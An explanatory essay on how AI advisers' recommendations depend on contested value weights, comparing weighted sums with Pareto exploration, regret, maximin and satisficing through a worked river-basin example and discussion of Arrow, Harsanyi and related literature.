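# Making AI recommendations robust to disagreement over value weights

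## How one weighted score can hide a choice of values

A common way to make a decision that serves several goals is to combine them into one score. An analyst rates each option on each goal, multiplies each rating by a weight for how much that goal counts, adds up the results and recommends the option with the highest total. AI advisers, meaning AI systems that rank or recommend options for the people who make the decision, can work the same way, with weights set by a programmer or learned in training. People who share the same goals may still weigh them differently, so an option's total depends on whose weights are used. Since the 1990s, researchers in a field called decision making under deep uncertainty have developed methods for choosing under such disagreement, mostly in planning for water, climate and energy. How well those methods carry over to AI advisers is a newer question with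 less evidence.

### Three plans for a river basin

Suppose a river authority has three plans and rates each from 0 to 100 on water supply and on river health. Let w be the weight on supply, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for river health. Plan A rates 90 on supply and 20 on river health, so it scores 90w + 20(1 − w), or 20 + 70w. Plan C rates 20 on supply and 90 on river health, so it scores 90 − 70w. Plan B rates 50 on both, so it scores 50 whatever the weight.

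| Plan | Water supply | River health | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 41 | 55 | 69 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 69 | 55 | 41 |

A and C tie at w = 0.5. Above that point A wins, and below it C wins. (B never comes first at any weight, though plenty of people might settle for it; the cause lies in the adding up.)

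Suppose an AI adviser does this sum and reports that A is best. Even if every rating is correct, that conclusion holds only for people who put more than half the weight on supply. A resident who cares more about the river gets an answer based on other people's priorities, presented as a finding about the plans. The report also doesn't show how far ahead A is. The user reads "A is best" whether A leads C by 1.4 points (at w = 0.51) or by 63 (at w = 0.95).

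In this example, water supply and river health are the *objectives*, the things the decision should achieve, and each has its own scale. The number w is a *value weight*, which sets how much one objective counts relative to the other, and the total is a *weighted sum*.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Two residents can object to plan A for different reasons. One thinks the rating is wrong because rainfall will decline and leave A's new reservoir half empty. The other accepts every number in the table but still wants C because the river matters more to them. Better hydrological evidence could in principle settle the first objection but not the second.

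RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives the usual definition of *deep uncertainty*, which exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities that go into it, or how to value the outcomes. *Normative uncertainty* is the part that concerns values: which outcomes matter, how much, and for whom. Usage varies, however. *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty* (Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel, 2026) separates the two terms, using deep uncertainty for contested models and probabilities and normative uncertainty for disagreement over values and trade-offs. *Governing climate risks in the face of normative uncertainties* (Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch, 2020) uses normative uncertainty in a more strictly moral sense, for cases where several incompatible options are each partly defensible or none is fully defensible.

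Facts and values can be hard to separate in a real calculation. In the World Bank working paper *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) ask whether New Orleans should spend $20 billion on defences against category 5 hurricanes. The benefit is the damage avoided in each future year, multiplied by the chance of the flood and reduced by a discount rate that gives later years less weight. US regulations require analysts to try rates of 7 and 3 percent. If such a hurricane strikes once in 500 years, the benefits are $1.3 billion at the higher rate and $6 billion at the lower, so the project fails at both. If climate change and sinking land raise the chance of such floods fivefold over the century, which is within the range of estimates the paper considers, the benefits become $2.4 billion and $23 billion, so the project fails at 7 percent but passes at 3. The discount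 rate, which Kalra and colleagues treat as a political choice resting on ethical judgment, therefore affects the verdict only under the second forecast, and people who disagree about the rate may first need to check whether the flood risk is high enough for it to matter.

The discount rate itself mixes facts and values. Economists derive it from the Ramsey formula, ρ + θg, where g is the economy's growth rate, which forecasters can estimate, θ reflects how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and ρ is a discount on later people's welfare merely because it comes later. According to *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), the dispute between the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern over how fast to cut emissions arose largely because they chose different values for ρ. The same paper notes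 that a planner who wants to follow the public's preferences, but does not know them, has a factual question about values. A survey might answer it, but if the survey finds that the public is sharply split, the planner faces the same problem the river authority did at the start.

### Where the weights sit in an AI adviser

Anyone can look up the weight w in the river authority's spreadsheet, but an AI adviser may hold its value weights in several places, some much harder to inspect.

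A choice of values is easiest to find when someone has written the objective by hand. RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) uses violent crime reduction as a case study to describe prompts that steer an AI system's policy proposals towards stated objectives, stakeholder needs and resource limits. A user can read such a prompt and object to it. But even a written formula can mislead, as *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) shows for a planning objective with eleven components, including unmet essential demand, corruption, environmental intensity and administrative cost. The formula adds them up, though nobody has established how much corruption is as bad as a given amount of volatility. The planning model draws the weights at random to allow for reasonable disagreement, but a component that ranges from 0 to 1 will still dominate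 one that barely moves, even if their weights are equal on average.

The river basin example shows the same effect. Suppose the authority rates river health from 0 to 10 and changes nothing else, so the plans now score 2, 5 and 9 for the river. A then beats C whenever w exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. A weight of 0.5 looks even-handed, but A wins by 46 points to 14.5. Some people also object that nothing can make up for a violation of rights. No rescaling can meet this objection, because a weighted sum still lets a large enough gain in output make up for one.

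Developers can instead learn the objective from people. They collect choices between pairs of answers, fit a *reward model* that predicts those choices with a score, and use the score to train the AI system. Who made the comparisons and what they preferred determine w, which nobody sets directly, and one score can merge the preferences of raters who disagree. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that AI systems should treat human values as uncertain, because treating an objective as fully specified leads to systematic misalignment. That is good advice when a system is unsure what a person wants, but it does not by itself settle what to recommend when two people clearly want different things.

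A language model given no weights will still rank the three plans if a user asks, and the ranking reflects leanings that nobody wrote down. Researchers can have the model express those leanings as numbers. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems…* (2026) uses weights that language models generated in two healthcare studies, one of outpatient care and one of an emergency department. Because the weights varied, the analysis treats them as a range and protects against the worst case within it.

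The choice of what to measure is the least visible of all, because an objective that nobody measures has a weight of zero. For example, the basin table has no column to show whether plan A would flood a village cemetery. Kalra and colleagues warn that the list of costs and benefits can reflect the analysts' priorities more than the stakeholders', and give greenhouse gas emissions as an example. People who want cheap power may leave emissions out when ranking new power plants, while people worried about the climate would put them near the top. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes a workshop on replacing home heating systems in which participants heavily contested the cost estimates and also asked why cost had such a dominant role in the planning. When they saw how much space each scenario would take up, they noticed another trade-off, between public space and values such as cost and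 collective action. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, observes that formal decision theory mostly applies after someone has drawn up the table of options and consequences, and offers limited guidance on how to draw it up.

The philosophical objection to hidden weights concerns authority. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that when people disagree about values and no theory can settle the disagreement, the norms built into an AI system may give some people illegitimate authority over others. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that representing many values is not enough for choices whose worth a person discovers only by living through them, and that an AI system should admit the limits of any value framework. This limits everything that follows, because a method that tries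 out different weights assumes that people have some idea of their own weights.

### Three methods that keep the weights open

*Pareto exploration* starts without weights. The analyst looks for *Pareto-optimal* options. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three basin plans are Pareto-optimal, so the residents would see all three and the trade-offs each involves. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reviews the tools for exploring such sets, which had developed separately in different fields.

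*Regret analysis* still involves weights, but many sets of them. Regret is how far an option's score falls below the best option's, given one future and one set of weights. At w = 0.8, plan A scores 76 and plan C scores 34, so C has a regret of 42 for anyone with that weight.

*Scenario discovery* searches many simulated cases for a simple description of those in which an option fails or a recommendation changes. For the basin, the description is that A stops winning when w drops below 0.5. With dozens of uncertain quantities, finding such a description requires an algorithm.

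Analysts often combine these tools. In RAND's Robust Decision Making (RDM), they stress-test a few proposed plans, use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which the plans fail, and revise them. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) describe an extension, Many-Objective Robust Decision Making, which begins with a computer search that generates a large set of candidate plans.

### "Predict then act" and "agree on decisions"

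RDM reverses the usual order of analysis. Slides by Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher who helped develop RDM, compare the two. The usual approach, "predict then act", starts by predicting future conditions, picks the best near-term decision for them, and then checks how sensitive that decision is to the conditions. RDM's approach, "agree on decisions", starts with a proposed strategy, stress-tests it, and uses the results to find strategies that hold up better. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* calls this running the analysis backward, and says it uses hundreds to thousands of different sets of assumptions.

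Kalra and colleagues explain that the order matters because stakeholders know the answer depends on the assumptions, so they press for assumptions that favour the option they already want. In the basin, the towns would argue for w = 0.6 and the anglers for w = 0.4, and they would be arguing about the weight instead of the river.

In the paper's example, four experts disagree about future rainfall and timber demand, and officials are choosing among three plans for managing a forest and its floods. Plan 1 has the highest net value if the future resembles the past, but the lowest if rainfall and timber demand both rise, when it falls 5 points short of the best plan on the paper's scale. Plans 2 and 3 fall no more than 1 point short in any of the four futures. Officials who fear the worst case can therefore drop Plan 1 without deciding which expert is right. However, the experts disagree about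 facts, and the paper compares the plans on a single measure, net present value.

To handle disagreement about values, the paper uses a different method: it keeps the measures separate. Analysts can count lives saved without anyone having to agree on a price for a life. A comparison of policies for greater Paris on five measures shows that a green belt makes housing less affordable, which suggests combining it with steps to lower building costs. A single total would have hidden both the problem and this possible solution.

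Kalra and colleagues grant that "predict then act" suits cases where forecasts are accurate, and that cost-benefit analysis ranks options unambiguously once everyone accepts its assumptions. Reversing the order gives up that ranking and cannot guarantee a deal, because the basin's residents would learn exactly where they disagree but might still not reach an agreement. Lempert also co-wrote the paper, so this account of the older approach comes partly from people who had developed the alternative.

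### Lempert's proposal for AI

Lempert (2019), in *Bezos World Or Levelers*, extended the contrast to AI. The title names two imagined futures. In one, current trends leave wealth and power with the few who own the machines; in the other, AI lets independent workers team up without large firms. Much of the essay is economic speculation, as Lempert acknowledges. The part relevant to AI advisers concerns algorithms like those behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, self-driving cars and Amazon's product recommendations, which start from a clear objective and take whatever action serves it best. People may set the objective, but the design aims to keep them out of the choices that follow. Lempert objects to this, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen's view that how people arrive at an outcome matters as well as the outcome, so that a quiet day at home is different from a day under house arrest.

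Lempert pointed to decision-support algorithms as a better model. They consider multiple scenarios, to allow for different views of how the world works, and multiple objectives, to allow for different interests and ethical frameworks. Researchers adapted many of them from classification and robust optimisation methods that originally ran without people. People now often use them in a process called "deliberation with analysis", in which participants discuss their objectives and options, the algorithms work out the consequences, and the participants then revise their objectives, options and framing of the problem.

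The essay is a proposal and includes no test on an AI system. Lempert calls such algorithms "at best a necessary condition" for the more equal future. Firms also have reasons to build the opposite kind, since they want customers to make choices that are good for the firm. Lempert says only that these processes "do seem to help" social outcomes, and he cites one earlier RAND study, which he co-authored.

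*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that, under present conditions, expert predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. It recommends that experts work with several models, expect to learn as they go, and develop robust solutions together with the people concerned. *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (Lempert, November 2025) argues that experts should help identify policies that turn out well whatever happens, instead of asking what will happen. Lempert's 2025 work is mainly about human experts, but an AI adviser could follow this advice and still mislead the residents of the river basin, who would disagree about what counts as turning out well even with a perfect forecast of the rain.

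## What Pareto sets show that weighted sums leave out

In the river basin example, plan B never gets the highest weighted score, yet neither of its rivals is better at everything. Pareto exploration would keep B on the list for people to consider. Theorists disagree about whether it should stay there, and there are theorems supporting each position.

### Why no weight selects plan B

Let zᵢ(x) be the rating of option x on objective i, where higher is better. Option y *dominates* option x if zᵢ(y) ≥ zᵢ(x) for every objective i and zⱼ(y) > zⱼ(x) for at least one objective j. Option x is Pareto-optimal if no available option dominates it. This is the standard definition, and *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) also uses it.

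B passes this test because A rates lower on the river (20 against 50) and C rates lower on supply (20 against 50). But B never has the highest weighted score. It scores 50 at every w, while the weighted scores of A and C always add up to 110, so the higher of them is at least 55.

On a graph of supply against river health, the straight line from A to C passes through (55, 55), and B lies below it. Choosing w is like setting the slope of a ruler and then sliding it outwards across the graph. The last plan the ruler touches has the highest weighted sum, and that plan is always A or C. If B rated 56 on both objectives, it would lie above the line and win for any w between about 0.486 and 0.514.

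A weighted sum with every weight above zero never recommends a dominated plan, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains. The reverse guarantee, that every Pareto-optimal option wins for some set of weights, needs a further condition. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) states this guarantee for convex problems. Roughly, a problem is convex if people can blend any two options and the blend does at least as well on every objective as the average of the two. If the authority could build half of A and half of C and get 55 on each objective, that blend would dominate B. But an authority usually has to build a whole dam or none, so such a blend is usually unavailable.

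Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested 99 weights on two artificial curves of 10,001 options each, one bowing towards the ideal point and the other away from it. On the second curve the weighted sum picked only the two ends, although every point was Pareto-optimal. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls the method problematic when nobody knows the shape of the curve in advance. Jumping between the ends can also turn a small disagreement about weights into a large one about plans. Two residents with weights of 0.49 and 0.51 nearly agree, but the weighted sum picks C for one and A for the other, the two most different plans on the list.

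Other formulas can reach B. One that Frommann tested scores each option mainly by its largest weighted shortfall from the best rating on each objective. In the basin, the best rating is 90 for both objectives. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 35 for A and C (half of 70) and 20 for B, so B wins. B also wins for any other w between about 0.36 and 0.64, and it has the smallest worst-case regret of the three. This formula includes its own value judgment that a big gain on one objective doesn't make up for a big shortfall on another.

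### What a weight means depends on the scale

A weight sets an exchange rate between two scores. In the basin, a weight of w on supply makes one point of supply worth w/(1 − w) points of river health, so w = 0.5 means one for one. When the authority switched to rating the river from 0 to 10, the same weight made one point of supply worth ten of the old river points, which is why A then won so easily. A request for "equal weight" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales. Ceyhan, who works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, adds that tuning such numbers may take many expensive attempts and still not produce a result that reflects what people want.

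Analysts often try to remove the problem by normalising, so that the worst option gets 0 for an objective and the best gets 100. That makes the meaning of a weight depend on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds plan D, which rates 20 on supply and 0 on the river. All three other plans dominate it, so nobody would choose it.

| Plan | Water supply | River health | Normalised score at w = 0.45, without D | Normalised score at w = 0.45, with D |
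|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 45.0 | 57.2 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 42.9 | 49.8 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| D | 20 | 0 | – | 0 |

Adding D changes the recommendation from C to A. The river scale now runs from 0 to 90 instead of 20 to 90, so A's poor river rating no longer counts as the worst possible. An AI adviser that normalises its scores could reverse its advice in this way, and a user who saw only the winner would not know why.

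A nonlinear rescaling of the ratings can make B win, which a linear one cannot. If the authority takes the square root of every rating, the step from 20 to 50 counts for more than the step from 50 to 80. At w = 0.5, A and C then score 6.98 each and B scores 7.07. B's exclusion therefore depends on the assumption that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Pareto dominance doesn't need this assumption because it depends only on which of two ratings is higher, so any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the Pareto set unchanged.

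### How a computer search approximates the set

With three plans, anyone can check for dominance by hand. A real authority might choose a reservoir size, a minimum release to the river for each month and a price for water in droughts, which gives too many combinations to list. Analysts commonly search these combinations with a multi-objective evolutionary algorithm, which *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) describes as improving a whole population of solutions at once.

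A typical version starts with, say, 100 random plans and runs each through a simulation to get its ratings. NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm of this kind, then sorts the plans into layers. The first layer holds the plans that no other plan dominates, the second holds those that only first-layer plans dominate, and so on. Within a layer, the algorithm favours plans whose ratings are far from their neighbours', so that the search covers a wide range of trade-offs. It picks parents from the better plans, combines their settings (crossover), makes small random changes (mutation) and simulates the offspring. It then pools parents and offspring, keeps the best 100 and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times. The algorithm never adds the objectives together, so a plan like B can survive.

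The result is an approximation, and the search may have missed a better plan. A common measure of progress is the hypervolume, the size of the region dominated by the plans found so far. A and C together dominate an area of 3,200, measured from zero on both objectives, and adding B raises it to 4,100.

Many algorithms also use *epsilon-dominance* to keep the set to a manageable size. The analyst chooses a step size, epsilon, for each objective, which divides the graph into boxes. The algorithm keeps at most one plan per box and discards any plan whose box is dominated by another occupied box. With steps of 5 points, two plans rated (61, 48) and (62, 47) share a box, so only one survives. This saves people from comparing near-duplicates, but choosing the step sizes is also a value judgment. If the analyst uses steps of 1 for supply and 10 for the river, a plan rated (60, 41) eliminates one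 rated (59, 49), because their river ratings fall in the same step. Residents then never see an option that offers eight more points of river health for one point of supply.

With more than three objectives, analysts often show the set on a parallel-axis plot. Each objective has its own vertical axis, usually with the best value at the top, and each plan is a line crossing every axis at its rating. In the basin, A's line falls from 90 to 20, C's rises from 20 to 90 and B's stays level at 50. Lines that cross between neighbouring axes indicate a trade-off. If one line is never below another and is above it somewhere, the first plan dominates the second. A reader can set a minimum on one axis, remove the lines below it and see how the remaining plans rate on the other objectives. Trade-offs between axes that are far apart are hard to see, and if the software stretches every axis from the worst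 value to the best, a difference of 2 points can look as large as one of 70. Hundreds of lines can overwhelm people even when the plot is well drawn.

### Arguments against a single ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the question of how a group could turn its members' rankings of some options into one collective ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure can meet four conditions together. The procedure must work for every combination of individual rankings, and it must put x above y whenever everyone does. Its ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank those two, and no one person's ranking may always prevail.

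The same proof applies if objectives replace people. Suppose three plans rank X, Y, Z on supply, Y, Z, X on effects on the river, and Z, X, Y on cost. X then beats Y on two of the three objectives, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so counting objectives produces a circle. In *Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives*, Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka (2015) inferred from the theorem that when planners combine performance measures, a few will dictate the design in unpredictable ways. They reported this kind of bias in a water supply study of the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas.

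Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out weighted sums. It covers only procedures that use rankings alone, while the basin table also records how much better one plan is than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen took Arrow's result to show that rankings alone hold too little information for a good social choice. A weighted sum on fixed scales meets all four conditions, though the normalised score fails the third, since adding D changed the order of A and C. A weighted sum also needs an exchange rate between objectives, which the rankings can't supply, so whoever uses one has to get the rate from somewhere else.

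Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, accepts that Arrow's conditions may not bind AI systems and builds instead on results from population ethics. One of these, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions that many people find hard to reject. The argument starts with a population H of very happy people. A mixed population M contains the same people, each slightly happier, plus a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The first condition implies that M is no worse than H. The second, which favours equality, implies that a population E of the same size as M, in which everyone has the same very low but positive welfare, is at least as good as M, provided that enough people were added. The third implies that raising everyone in E by a tiny amount gives a better population, E+. The fourth implies that some very happy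 population, which we can take to be H, is at least as good as any population with very low welfare, including E+. So E+ is better than E, which is at least as good as M, which is at least as good as H, which is at least as good as E+. No consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

Eckersley considers AI systems whose rankings of outcomes can be uncertain. The first theorem allows gaps, where the ranking treats two outcomes as incomparable. At least two of the conditions must be left uncertain, because with only one gap, the remaining comparisons chain together and settle the missing one against its condition. The second theorem uses probabilities instead. In a circle of n conditions, every complete ranking breaks at least one, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least 1/n. For the four conditions above, that minimum is 25 percent.

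Eckersley concludes that AI systems in high-stakes uses should not rank every pair of outcomes with certainty. One proposed rule is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise to ask for human supervision. This conclusion goes further than the proofs, which apply only if every condition is accepted. Some philosophers reject a condition and accept that a big enough population of barely worthwhile lives would be better than H. Eckersley calls it irresponsible to build one such answer into an AI system while people disagree so widely, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the proofs. The proofs also don't apply to the basin, where a weighted sum of two ratings produces no circle. Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts exist among goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and that powerful agents whose objectives contain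 no uncertainty will disempower others.

The philosopher Kangyu Wang raises a different objection in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), arguing that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equal. A small improvement can test for this. Suppose a resident cannot choose between A and C. If the two were equally good, raising A's supply rating from 90 to 91 would make A the better choice. If the resident is still torn, the plans were not equal. A weighted sum cannot represent that state of mind, since at w = 0.5 it ties A and C at 55 and then scores the improved A half a point higher.

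Wang argues that a Pareto set cannot identify such cases either. If one objective is saving lives and the other is eating cake, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal, but the choice between them isn't hard. Two baskets of fruit that a shopper likes equally can also both be Pareto-optimal. The set shows that a trade-off exists, but not whether the choice is obvious, a matter of indifference or agonising.

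Wang suggests giving an AI agent several scoring rules with slightly different weights and letting it prefer an option only when all the rules agree. In the basin, rules with w at 0.45 and 0.55 disagree about A and C, and they still disagree after A gains its extra point, so the agent would correctly report a hard choice. Wang has not tested this idea, and explicitly limits the argument to AI agents that make decisions themselves, such as driving software, excluding language models that advise people. A model that advises people can leave a hard choice to them if it recognises that the choice is hard.

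### The case for adding up

The strongest support for weighted sums comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person, and society as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains two conditions this includes. Independence means that mixing the same third prospect into two others doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that no prospect is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. The theorem also assumes that if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society. Harsanyi proved from these assumptions that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

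Suppose that in the basin, the towns care only about supply, the anglers care only about the river, and the ratings measure their utilities. A coin toss between A and C gives each group an expected utility of (90 + 20)/2 = 55, while B gives each a certain 50, so both groups prefer the toss. By Harsanyi's last condition, society should prefer it too. But a toss cannot be better than both of its possible results, so at least one of A and C must be better than B. On these assumptions, the weighted sum correctly leaves B out.

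A defender of B can question the assumptions. If the towns dread a rating of 20, their utility may follow the square root of the rating, which gives the toss an expected utility of 6.98 and B a utility of 7.07. Others may agree that the toss looks better to everyone beforehand but object that it is certain to leave one group with 20. The toss also has known odds, which people facing deep uncertainty lack. Sen and John Weymark also objected that the utilities in the theorem describe choices among gambles and may not measure well-being. *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a precise, independent scale that those utilities could misrepresent.

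Even someone who accepts every premise of Harsanyi's theorem still has to find the weights. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI system that serves many people and concludes that the system maximises a weighted sum, but does not derive the weights. The theorem also weights people, whereas the river authority weights objectives. And it requires society to be able to compare any two prospects. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, drops that requirement for both individuals and society and obtains a set of weighted sums instead of one. This result, which builds on Harsanyi's theorem, is close to what Wang proposes for AI agents.

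A more practical defence of weighted sums is that people who choose from a Pareto set weigh the objectives anyway. Frommann writes that picking a single design requires a scoring formula or an equivalent model of preferences. By the theorem in Williams and Cai, any Pareto-optimal choice in a convex problem is the best one for some set of weights, so an observer could infer weights from the choice. This works only partly in the basin. Choosing A implies that w is at least 0.5, which is a wide range. Choosing B doesn't correspond to any weight, although it may imply some other rule, such as a minimum of 40 on each objective.

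Some critics correctly add that when values truly conflict, somebody's have to lose, and they consider adding up utilities a fair way to decide whose. The anglers get 70 points less under A than under C, the towns get 70 less under C than under A, and under B each group gets 40 less than under its favourite. A Pareto set cannot remove these losses, but it excludes plans that make some group worse off without benefiting another. It would exclude a plan that rates 45 on both objectives, which neither group should accept because B is better for both.

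### Whether choosing openly makes a difference

Even if every final choice reflects some weighting, setting the weights before the analysis can lead to a different plan than choosing from the full list at the end. Residents who see the whole list can choose B, which no weight agreed on beforehand would select. People may also not know their weights until they see the options. Ceyhan notes that methods that let people revise their preferences during the search are especially useful when people learn about the feasible trade-offs as they go. Someone who starts with w = 0.5 may reconsider after learning that this weight produces a tie between two extremes.

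Fixing the weights before people see the plans makes it harder for them to choose weights that suit the plan they already want, but it also means they can't judge what they are committing to.

Openness also depends on who translates preferences into numbers. In Ceyhan's system, a user asks for a different solution in ordinary language, a language model turns the request into a scoring formula with specific settings, and a solver returns the best option under that formula. In simulations where another language model played the user, the system tried fewer solutions than established interactive methods, but the quality of its results was less consistent. When Ceyhan applied it to past courier assignments, it sometimes mistranslated what the user wanted. The system therefore explains how it interpreted each request, and Ceyhan recommends letting users see and correct the settings. Without that,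 the conversation would feel open even though users couldn't see the weights. Each simulation involved only one decision-maker, so the results don't show whether people who disagree would reach a settlement.

### What a Pareto set still conceals

If nobody measures an objective, the Pareto set can leave out options that do well on it. Suppose the authority had also considered plan E, which rates 45 on both supply and river health. B dominates E, so the search discards E. But if E is the only plan that doesn't flood the village cemetery, it becomes Pareto-optimal once protecting the cemetery is added as an objective. Villagers who saw only the original Pareto set would not know that E existed.

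With too many objectives, a Pareto set rules out almost nothing. Among 100 options with independent random ratings, about 5 on average are Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about 14 with three, and more than 90 with ten. Real objectives are often positively correlated, which makes the set smaller, but someone still has to decide which ones to include. Each objective can also contain a weighted sum. If "water supply" is an average over ten towns, a plan that leaves one town without water can still score well on every objective.

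Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) similarly argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that a designer's choice of model and training data limits which rankings of values an AI system can express. They want the people affected to have ways to dissent while a system is being designed, trained and used, because the most important exclusions may happen before it produces a list of options.

Someone must also choose an option from the Pareto set. Wang describes a study of how far donated livers should travel, in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies. They plotted outcomes including total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance. They left the choice among the undominated policies to what Wang calls the policy community. The plots cannot determine who belongs to that community or whether patients have a say in it. Once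 its members choose a policy, an algorithm ranks the candidates for each liver by a single score.

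## Regret and minimum standards when the weights are disputed

The river authority still has to choose one of its three plans. If the residents can't agree on a weight, it can compare the plans across many weights or use minimum standards instead of weights. Plan B, which no weighted sum selects, does well under several rules of these kinds. But each rule contains its own value judgment, which residents can also dispute.

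### How the measures work

Let S be the set of futures under consideration, W the set of weights, and zᵢ(x, s) the rating of option x on objective i in future s. The weighted score of x is

V(x, s, w) = w₁z₁(x, s) + w₂z₂(x, s) + …

Its regret, the shortfall from the best available option y, is

R(x, s, w) = [highest V(y, s, w) over all y] − V(x, s, w)

*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, finds each option's largest regret over every s in S and w in W and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Maximin* picks the option whose lowest score V over the same cases is highest. A *satisficing* measure needs no weights. The analyst sets a minimum standard tᵢ for each objective and calculates the share of futures in which the option meets all of them (zᵢ(x, s) ≥ tᵢ for every i). *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends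 this approach under the name "robust satisficing", which means deciding what outcome is good enough, then looking for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances.

Suppose rainfall in the basin will either hold steady or decline. If it holds steady, the plans keep their earlier ratings. If it declines, A rates 45 on supply and 10 on the river, B rates 40 on both, and C rates 10 on supply and 70 on the river.

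| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret, w from 0 to 1 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Largest regret, w from 0.45 to 0.55 | 17.25 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Lowest score, w from 0 to 1 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Lowest score, w from 0.45 to 0.55 | 25.75 | 40 | 37 |
| Futures with at least 40 on both objectives | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Futures with at least 45 on both objectives | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

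With the narrower range of weights, minimax regret picks C and maximin picks B, although both use the same ratings. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse these two rules, which agree only in special cases.

Minimax regret rests on the value judgment that only the largest loss, compared with what was possible, matters. It ranks a plan in which every resident loses 40 points above one in which a single resident loses 41 and the others lose nothing.

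Maximin ranks plans by how badly off people end up, whether or not any plan could have helped them. When W includes every weight, an option's lowest score is its lowest rating on any objective, so the worst-rated objective gets absolute priority. Suppose the authority adds flood safety as a third objective, and A, B and C rate 5, 3 and 4 on it in both futures. Maximin now picks A because of a one-point lead on an objective that no plan improves much. Minimax regret still picks B, because the regrets on flood safety are only 0, 2 and 1.

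Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, make the same point about futures, that one disastrous future that hurts every option about equally can determine the result of a worst-case comparison of costs. They also compared the rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely futures and costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret chose options with an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for the rule that minimises the highest cost.

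Setting the standards in satisficing is a value judgment. Exceeding a standard earns no extra credit, and a rating of 39 against a standard of 40 fails just as a rating of 0 does. Raising both standards from 40 to 45 halves B's result, and raising them to 51 reduces it to zero. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, say that a satisficing measure can be anything from bold to very cautious, depending on the threshold. They suggest satisficing for hard limits, such as a city's need for enough water, and regret where planners worry about paying for capacity they may not need. If one plan beats another in every future, all the measures they compare rank the two the same way. Otherwise, the choice of measure can determine which plan ranks higher, as *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) reports for a case in North Carolina.

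### The range of weights is a value choice

From here on, assume that rainfall holds, so that the residents disagree only about w. If the authority allows every weight from 0 to 1, the largest regret is 70 for both A and C, and 40 for B, so minimax regret picks B.

Now suppose everyone agrees that w lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The largest regret falls to 7 for A and C, but only to 8.5 for B. B is a good compromise between people who disagree strongly, but it comes last here because they nearly agree. If the range is centred on 0.5, B's largest regret is the lowest of the three only when the range is wider than about 0.43 to 0.57.

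The range doesn't have to be centred on 0.5, and that gives each side something to argue about.

| Weights admitted | A's largest regret | B's largest regret | C's largest regret | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 28 | 19 | 14 | C |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 28 | 19 | 28 | B |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 14 | 19 | 28 | A |

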